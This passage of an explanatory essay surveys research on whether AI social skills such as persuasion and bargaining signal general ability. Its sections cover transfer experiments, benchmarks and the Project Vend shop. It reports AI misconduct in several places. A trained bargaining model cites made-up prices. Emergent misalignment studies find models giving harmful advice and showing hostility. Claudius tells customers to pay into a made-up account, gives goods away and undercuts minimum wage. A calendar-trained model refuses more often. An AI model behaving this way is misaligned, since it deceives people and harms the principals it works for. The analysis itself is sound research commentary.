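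Zamani and colleagues also compared the Qwen models with and without extended reasoning before the answer, a technique that has greatly improved AI's mathematics. Extended reasoning raised the largest model's score on emotion from 41.0% to 48.8% but slightly lowered its scores on the other three tests. The comparison with people is weak because only three people took part and they answered a tenth of the questions.

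### What makes a model more persuasive

The evidence is much stronger for persuasion, where researchers have varied models' size and training separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, run by members of the team that later held the contest between AI and expert persuaders. The researchers had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues and measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale.

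Models trained with more computing power were more persuasive, by an average of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase. When the researchers gave a set of open models the same further training in conversation, the gain among them was 1.83 points. This is good evidence that whatever larger models learn from predicting text also helps them persuade, since the later training can't explain the difference.

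The trend nearly disappeared among models that companies had trained further in their own ways. The estimated gain was 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in computing, and the data were consistent with no gain. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated computing power but different later training differed by 3.50 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, a difference that large would take roughly 160 times as much computing.

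Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised persuasiveness by 2.32 points for two open models, but only by about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

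Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the other person's moral values, or to use a listening technique from political canvassing, made it less persuasive than that basic instruction. Giving models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. These results fit the later contest, in which AI's advantage seemed to come largely from the volume of information it could produce. Larger models may persuade better mainly because they know more, in which case the link between size and persuasion would be weak evidence of how well they understand people.

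These experiments support part of each explanation. When models had the same later training, their persuasiveness rose with scale, as the deep explanation predicts. But developers could also raise it separately, as the contingent explanation predicts, and by more than they would gain from a tenfold increase in computing. Comparing finished models can't show whether work on one ability improves others, so testing that requires training experiments.

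A model's social success can be a misleading sign of its general ability. The clearest example is Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. When the reward model chose its replies, its effect on people's opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Someone who had only discussed politics with the two models would have had no reason to think GPT-4o was more capable.

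## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

A training experiment can show whether training a model on mathematics makes it better at consoling people, which a comparison of finished models can't. Researchers make identical copies of a model, train one on mathematics and another on conversation, keep everything else the same and give every copy the same tests. If the copy trained only on mathematics then writes better condolence letters than the original, the training caused the improvement, unless it was due to chance.

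To see how much carries over, we can compare the gain from practising something else with the gain from practising the task itself:

share carried over = (score after other practice − original score) / (score after direct practice − original score)

A share of 100% means that practising something else helped just as much, and a negative share means that it did harm.

### Mathematics and conversation

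Yin and colleagues trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model with different prompts and rewards, then tested each copy on both mathematics and conversation. They trained some copies on competition mathematics, some on everyday chat requests, and others on questions from the web, mostly about science.

On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, the original model scored 71.6%. Training on mathematics with a checker added 8.2 points, and training on chat with a reward model added 7.6, or 93% as much. Mathematics training carried over to chat much less fully. It added 25.6 points on AlpacaEval, the test of open-ended conversation, which is 45% of the 56.9 points that chat training added.

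Only 4.4% of the prompts in the chat training were about mathematics or statistics. More typical ones asked for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong or for help with a school science project. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning. That is plausible, since people comparing two replies probably tend to prefer the one that makes sense.

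The kinds of prompt and reward used in training hardly affected the model's mathematics scores, but both affected its conversation scores. Every combination of one kind of prompt and one kind of reward produced a MATH500 score between 77.6% and 79.8%. Training on web questions with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score to 47.8%, between the scores from training on mathematics and chat prompts, but using a checker instead raised it only to 35.1%. More checkable questions didn't help either. Another team's model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many, scored 30.3%.

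Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model and with one from another company. The table gives the share carried over in each case, and includes Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended requests.

| Starting model | Chat to MATH500 | Mathematics to AlpacaEval | Mathematics to Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 93% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90% | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 113% | 17% | 6% |

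The Llama model gained only three or four points on MATH500 from either kind of training, so its 113% is mostly noise. Training on mathematics barely improved its conversation. Meta had already trained this model to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen models had only been trained to predict text.

One likely reason is that the Qwen models still had basic things to learn, such as how to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, the original four-billion-parameter model hit the length limit in about a quarter of its answers, and mathematics training cut that to 3%. A model that learns to finish its answers will do better in conversation whatever task it practised, so the 45% probably overstates how much mathematical skill itself helps.

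The gains in mathematics may have a similar explanation, since chat training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. On 90 problems from a hard school competition, the original model was right 7.7% of the time on a single attempt, but solved a third of them at least once when given 32 attempts at each. Chat training raised its single-attempt success rate to 11.7%, but with 32 attempts the model solved only three more problems than before.

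A second AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower conversation scores than the first, but it still scored the chat-trained copy above the math-trained one on AlpacaEval, 21.9% to 8.9%. Neither conversation test measures social skill directly, since a model could get much better at tasks like recommending hotels without getting better at responding to someone who is grieving.

These results give the verifiability argument some support, because practice with checkable answers was a poor substitute for practice at conversation. But they also count against the view that training improves only the skill being trained, because practice at answering everyday requests improved the model's mathematics about as much as practice at mathematics did.

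### When practice does harm

Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 existing models with their versions from before reinforcement training. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on tests in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 on tests in other subjects. But six of the 18 improved on other subjects, one of them by 24 points, while three lost more than 20.

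Those models differed in many ways besides their subjects, so Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points but lowered the average score on everything else by 1.8 points. Programming scores rose, while scores on questions about medicine, law and finance fell. Training on programming also lowered scores on those questions.

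The third copy was trained on knowledge questions from many subjects. It got better at mathematics, which agrees with what Yin and colleagues found for chat, but worse at the knowledge tests. If training on some knowledge questions doesn't help with others, the questions probably don't all draw on one skill. Dealing with people may not draw on one skill either.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found a much larger loss. After they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, its average score on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. With the same training, a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%.

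A model can show a loss like this without having forgotten how to program. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-following version on logic puzzles, always using the same layout for questions and answers. It then solved 73.2% of MATH500 in that layout but only 1.8% in the layout Qwen models normally use. It evidently still had the mathematical ability, but the change of layout stopped it from giving correct answers.

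Learning the answer format can also create apparent gains. The original model scored 0.3% on a set of logic puzzles, and 31% after training on programming alone. The instruction-following version scored 31.5% on the same puzzles before any of this training and 32.1% after it, so the programming practice had probably taught the original model to give its answers in the required form.

But format doesn't explain all transfer. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions on different families of puzzles. Training on tasks that involve carrying out a procedure raised the model's algebra score from 24% to 53%, and training on games raised it to 46%. Some scores fell, but by at most 2.3 points.

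Differences in design help explain why these teams disagree. Yin and colleagues mostly used models fresh from text prediction, which almost any practice could improve a lot. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to reason by training on another model's worked solutions. Their tests also required knowledge of medicine and law, which training on mathematics could not supply. The chat prompts covered topics from travel to business, while Countdown is a single puzzle that the model practised repeatedly.

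The training method also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained the model to imitate 5,000 conversations, rather than rewarding it for writing good replies of its own, its MATH500 score fell from 71.6% to 46.2%.

Developers can prevent much of the harm by mixing subjects during training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on a mixture of mathematics and puzzles lowered the model's programming score by 23 points, but adding programming problems to the mixture removed the loss. A good score on a task may therefore show only that the developers included that task in training.

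### Six bargaining games

None of these experiments tested soft skills. Hua and colleagues tested some directly with a training method they call SocialRL. They trained separate copies of a four-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions, each on one of six games, then had every copy play all six.

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. Craigslist and Marketplace are negotiations over the price of a single item. In the job interview, a worker and a recruiter settle salary, holidays, position, workplace and company. In Calendar, an agent arranges a meeting for its user. Marketplace and Calendar come from Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, where larger models had bargained badly. The model was rewarded only at the end of each game, with a score from 0 to 1 for how good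 the outcome was for its side.

The first row of the table gives the original model's scores on the six games. Each of the other rows shows the change in those scores after training on one game.

| Practised | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Deal or No Deal | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
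| CaSiNo | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Craigslist | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| Job interview | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.12 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Calendar | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.24 | 0.00 |
| Marketplace | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.18 | −0.11 | −0.03 | +0.66 |

Training on either of the two price games greatly improved the model's play in the other. The transcripts suggest this is because it learned to keep its limit secret, open low and give way slowly, which helps in any haggle over a price. The original model revealed the most it could pay or mentioned its budget in 62% of its opening messages in Marketplace. On Craigslist, with an item listed at $275 and a target of $209, it opened at $209 and paid the full $275. After training, it opened at $150, refused an offer of $250 and paid $190.

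Hua and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the structure of the games, and that structurally isolated games produce no transfer. The results for the price games fit this conclusion well. Those for Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo fit it less well, because both games are about dividing goods, yet practising one changed performance on the other by no more than the variation between repeated tests. Practising Calendar, rather than having no effect, made the model much worse at Craigslist and job interviews.

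Practising calendar scheduling made the model more likely to refuse. It arranged a meeting in 74% of games, compared with 92% for a copy without that practice, though the meetings it did arrange were at better times. Refusing more often may hurt the model's results in a negotiation where failing to reach a deal earns nothing, but Hua and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Negotiation evidently didn't improve as a single skill, at least in this model. A company that trained its chatbot to haggle with suppliers shouldn't assume it would also get better at agreeing a repayment plan with a customer.

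Hua and colleagues also trained one copy on all six games in turn, using the table to choose the order in which training on later games would least harm performance on earlier ones. This copy averaged 0.627, up from 0.389 for the original model. A random order gave about 0.58, and a deliberately bad order gave 0.56. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model in general, averaged 0.613, although the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708.

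The small model's narrow win over GPT-5.2 is weak evidence of general ability, because the small model had practised these games. It does show that a developer can give a small model a specific social skill without making it good at everything else, so an AI that bargains as well as GPT-5.2 may differ from it in other ways.

The combined training also produced more transfer than the table would suggest. The copy that practised only Calendar scored 0.54 on it, whereas the copy that practised all six games scored 0.74. Most of the extra improvement came while it was practising the two games about dividing goods. Skills that help each other little one at a time may help more in combination, and experiments that train only one skill would not show this.

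### What to know about the other side

Hua and colleagues also examined which kind of insight into the other party is associated with better deals. The model had to write what it thought the other side wanted before choosing each move, and how it expected them to respond afterward. Asking the original model to do this without further training lowered its average score on four of the games from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples of such reasoning by GPT-5.2 raised the average to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on moves alone.

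Among the trained versions, those that were better at predicting the other side's next move got better deals, but being better at inferring what the other side wanted made little difference. This fits the distinction Moore and colleagues drew between knowing someone's beliefs and knowing what would change them. The phone company's chatbot might correctly infer that the bereaved daughter wants the bills to stop, but not foresee that she will hang up if it asks for the death certificate again.

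The finding is a correlation, and Hua and colleagues don't say how strong it is. One simple explanation for it is that the model's ability to infer preferences varied too little between versions to explain much of the difference in their results, even if every version needs that ability. The model inferred preferences correctly 62% of the time before training and between 63% and 71% afterwards, while its predictions of the next move improved by about 30 percentage points.

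### Whether dispositions spread more easily than skills

The bargaining model picked up a bad habit as well as good ones. The Craigslist game provides no information about what similar items sell for, but the trained model often cited such prices, some of them made up. Hua and colleagues didn't test whether a model that has learned to bluff when bargaining will also bluff about refunds, but there is a body of research on a similar question.

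"Emergent misalignment" is broad bad behaviour that follows training on one narrow fault. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They trained a model to write code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to people. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference presumably came from what the examples implied about the writer's intentions. This fits Andreas's argument that language models represent the intentions behind a text and write accordingly.

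Such a fault also seems hard to keep narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites earlier work which found that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

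By contrast, the skills in the other experiments usually improved most on the task the model had practised, and the gains often shrank or became losses on other tasks. One possible reason is that a disposition such as carelessness about the user's interests can affect any reply, whereas a skill helps only where the task calls for it. Another is that a model trained on human writing can already produce both kind and cruel replies, so training only has to change which it tends to produce. That should be easier than teaching it something new. The mathematics gains that Yin and colleagues got from chat training may have come easily for the same reason, since the model could already solve most of those problems some of the time.

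There are reasons to be cautious about this contrast. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, and they could partly predict how well a model would behave on particular questions from its internal state before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that researchers should explain the effect through the training data instead of attributing a personality to the model. On that account, a fault spreads to whatever the original model already treats as similar to the training examples. One could describe the transfer between the two price games the same way, in which case dispositions and skills would differ only in how many situations the model treats as similar.

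None of these studies measured a disposition and a skill in the same experiment, though it would be fairly simple to do. Researchers could train a model to be patient and attentive with bereaved customers, then test it with customers who are angry about a late delivery. They could measure whether it stays patient and whether it finds out what each customer needs. If dispositions spread more easily than skills, its patience should carry over better than its ability to find out what customers need.

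The answer would matter especially for soft skills, because patience, honesty and warmth are partly dispositions. A little training might then change a chatbot's manner almost everywhere, for better or worse. For example, if a phone company trained its chatbot to push insurance on reluctant customers, the chatbot might also become pushier with bereaved customers.

### From small models to large ones

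All of the experiments on skills trained models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger. Yin and colleagues got similar results at four and eight billion parameters, which is reassuring but covers a very small part of the range. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same families and found that, as size increased, gains in practised subjects grew more than gains elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that transfer improves automatically with scale, but they compared only a few families, and none of the models was close in size to the largest in use.

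Developers have also already trained large models on many subjects, so practice of any one kind adds less. Hackenburg and colleagues saw something similar with persuasion, where their reward model helped much less with models that companies had already trained extensively. Broad training should also protect large models from the kind of harm that training on Countdown did.

OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and programming between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, but their average scores in the six bargaining games did not rise. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.625, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.619 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.613. This is some evidence that gains in mathematics and programming don't carry over freely to bargaining. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.708. It may have improved because it was a better model overall or because OpenAI had started training for negotiation, and outsiders can't tell which.

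## Whether breadth extends to unfamiliar tasks and whole jobs

One way around the secrecy about training data is to test models on tasks nobody could have trained them for. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run such tests. In March 2026 the foundation introduced 135 small video games that come without instructions.

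### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and the screen changes after each move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to try things, notice, for example, that one shape moves and another blocks its way, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

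The foundation wanted games that resist practice because its earlier ARC puzzles had turned out to be vulnerable to it. A developer could have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles like the published ones, check the answers automatically and train the model on the results. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

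The new games avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and any resemblance to existing video games. Players need only what a small child knows, such as that objects persist, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. The designers considered two games too alike if one short program could solve both. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It kept the other 110 private and made them harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

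A player's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure, which comes from a fairly good first-time player. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. A score near 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary person would get.

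### Two scores for one model

AI went from almost nothing to the top of the scale in six months.

| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context tools | 99.9% |

The March figure has been revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, when the foundation compared models with the second-best of ten players. By April the foundation was using a less demanding human baseline. The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

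Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the screen and passes its moves to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after every move. The other harness keeps that reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long game into a summary. Both are general features of OpenAI's own products and contain no advice about the games.

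OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the private games, and the company found that Sol had to work out each game from scratch on every turn. Turning on the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra also scored higher with OpenAI's tools, reaching 96.7% with extended reasoning switched off. That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning and the standard harness. Poor memory must therefore have caused much of what looked like poor reasoning.

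The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with Opus 5, because both played under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many people, including TNW itself, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. But the 99.9% seems more relevant for judging what Astra can do in practice. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and Astra would too in most products built on it.

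The 99.9% is also much better evidence of generality than some earlier high scores. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University wrote a harness with strategies based on a few of the games. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another. Astra succeeded on nearly all of 55 private games without such help.

With OpenAI's tools and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Sceptics who argue as Chollet does had predicted that scores would drop sharply on unfamiliar tasks. On these games, the drop was large in March but had disappeared by September.

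OpenAI may still have prepared for the private games. Keeping them private guards against memorised answers, but a developer had almost six months to train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. The foundation tries to discount scores gained that way, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data.

Counting actions also leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to count. His definition divides by everything a system knew or experienced before it reached a given level of skill, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made inside a game. A person and a model that both finish in ten moves may have needed very different amounts of training. The costs also differed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

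ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. Trial and error is riskier with people than in these games. A player can press a key to find out what it does and can often undo the move, but the phone company's chatbot can't take back a reply that upsets the bereaved daughter.

### Longer tasks

Most work also lasts longer than a puzzle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task can be before AI systems start to fail at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for each model, which one can write as

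chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes much sooner.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses figures from METR's data file, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours but an 80% horizon of only 49 minutes. Those values imply that it would succeed at about 16% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. A company that needs reliable work may therefore have gained much less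 than the increase in the better-known 50% horizon would suggest, although both horizons are rough estimates.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of a given length, and its success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its abilities were uneven even within software work of about the same length.

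### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so there is little data to fit the curve to. The uncertainty starts well below 16 hours, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But no variation of the analysis changed the horizons' doubling time by as much as 10%. The chart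 is evidently a better guide to how fast models improve on these tasks than to the length of task a given model can do.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that among tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, length makes little difference to how hard AI finds them. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although the chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

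METR also found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In its 2025 comparison, horizons for operating a computer by sight were about 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software or mathematics. The optimists' prediction that abilities rise together can therefore be true even if a model remains far worse at some tasks than at others.

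### Why a long horizon is not a job

An eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could take over an eight-hour shift. METR gives three reasons. It timed people who were new to the tasks, and they work more slowly than experienced employees would. Its tasks come from only a few fields. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and success that is harder to define. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

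Task length can be the wrong thing to measure. METR points out that a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, because they can be done separately. By the same reasoning, a call centre agent's shift of 40 calls is 40 tasks of a few minutes each, which was within the horizon of models several years ago. If a chatbot still can't replace that agent, something other than length is the obstacle, such as not knowing what the company did for a similar customer last month.

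METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

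These results are what we would expect from Karpathy and Wei's argument about verifiability, but they come from only two tasks, both close to METR's own work. Researchers also reject many of each other's ideas, so the failure of every design counts against AI only if human proposals would have done better.

### Work that someone would pay for

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 test AI on real paid work instead of puzzles, and their first results differed widely. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

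For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animated videos, architectural plans and small games. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap between the two results is now more informative than either figure. GDPval's tasks mostly ended in documents, which language models are good at, while the freelance projects needed many kinds of file and often took much longer. GDPval's evaluators also compared pieces of work and could prefer one report to another even if neither was ready to use, whereas the freelance work had to be good enough for a client to accept. Someone could have concluded from the GDPval result alone that AI was close to doing most office jobs, or from the freelance result alone that it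 was nowhere near.

OpenAI defines AGI partly in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that the company published no GDPval result for Astra. This leaves Astra with a near-perfect score at unfamiliar games but no matching score for ordinary work.

In both benchmarks, the AI also received the whole assignment in a written brief. It never had to ask a client what he really wanted or tell him that his deadline was impossible. Testing whether it can do these things requires customers.

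### A shop run by Claude

In *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with the company Andon Labs, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and chatted with customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

Claudius did several things well. It found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and started taking advance orders when an employee suggested it. It also refused requests for harmful goods. But it lost money, mostly because of how it dealt with people.

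One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes, and it gave some items away. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told people to send money to an account it had made up. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed with the point and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

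Any one of these messages would probably have charmed a customer. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Hua and colleagues explained weak bargaining by AI agents the same way, and the shop shows the harm this habit does when it continues for weeks. Claudius could recognize the mistake once someone pointed it out, but it didn't keep acting on what it had agreed, a failure that a test of short conversations would never reveal.

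Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and given it a record of customers and clearer information about what each item had cost. It also made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and the shop mostly stopped losing money.

Anthropic had also added an AI chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credit went up. Both agents were versions of Claude and had much the same weakness. Drexler pictures many services supervising one another, but this supervision works less well if they all share a fault.

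Staff could still lead the agents into mistakes. Both agents supported a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until somebody mentioned that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. After hearing about shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard below California's minimum wage.

The customers were mostly people who work on AI and enjoyed tricking it, so an ordinary shop would have been easier for Claudius. The upgrade also changed the models, tools and rules at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the procedures. If that is right, part of the improvement came from people supplying good business habits, just as people had supplied the character in the Turing test and the preparation in the negotiation contest.

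### The whole profile

One could avoid arguing over single tests by listing all the abilities people have and measuring each. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose such a list for Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight of the list's ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the eight.

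They define social cognition as the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately. Treating it as a composite fits the examples of social skill in this subject fairly well. To learn about the voicemail greeting before closing the account, the chatbot has to notice the daughter hesitating, realise it doesn't know why, hold back from finishing the job and ask. Failing at any of these steps would spoil the result, however kindly the chatbot worded its reply.

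If social cognition draws on the other faculties, success on a social test would be some evidence of broad ability, as the popular claim assumes, but only if the test requires those faculties. Running a shop for a month, for example, tests memory and self-restraint, which writing one kind reply to a stranger hardly does.

Burnell and colleagues propose profiling a system across ten faculties. For each faculty, they would compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and report the share it outperforms. They expect a system that falls well short on even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

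Nobody can yet fill in the profile properly. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking, especially for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions, as Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. The lack of tests makes it harder to argue from AI's social skill to its general ability, because social skill is among the abilities that researchers can measure least well.

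Hendrycks and colleagues had already scored models on a similar list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and measured models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Social ability has no category of its own, and theory of mind is a small part of on-the-spot reasoning.

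Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts like this one don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. A single total can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory would score 90%, but it would struggle in a job that requires remembering customers from one day to the next. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, better memory within a game raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

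Both schemes measure a system's abilities but not its tendencies, which Burnell and colleagues say need separate study. Claudius's trouble with discounts was largely a matter of tendency, since it could explain why they were a bad idea. A system could therefore score highly for social cognition and still give away goods it was supposed to sell.

### How forecasters read the record

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will soon do whole jobs, especially the job of AI researcher. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and improving themselves from then on.

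Some recent evidence seems to fit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an 11-week METR investigation found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. He says a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

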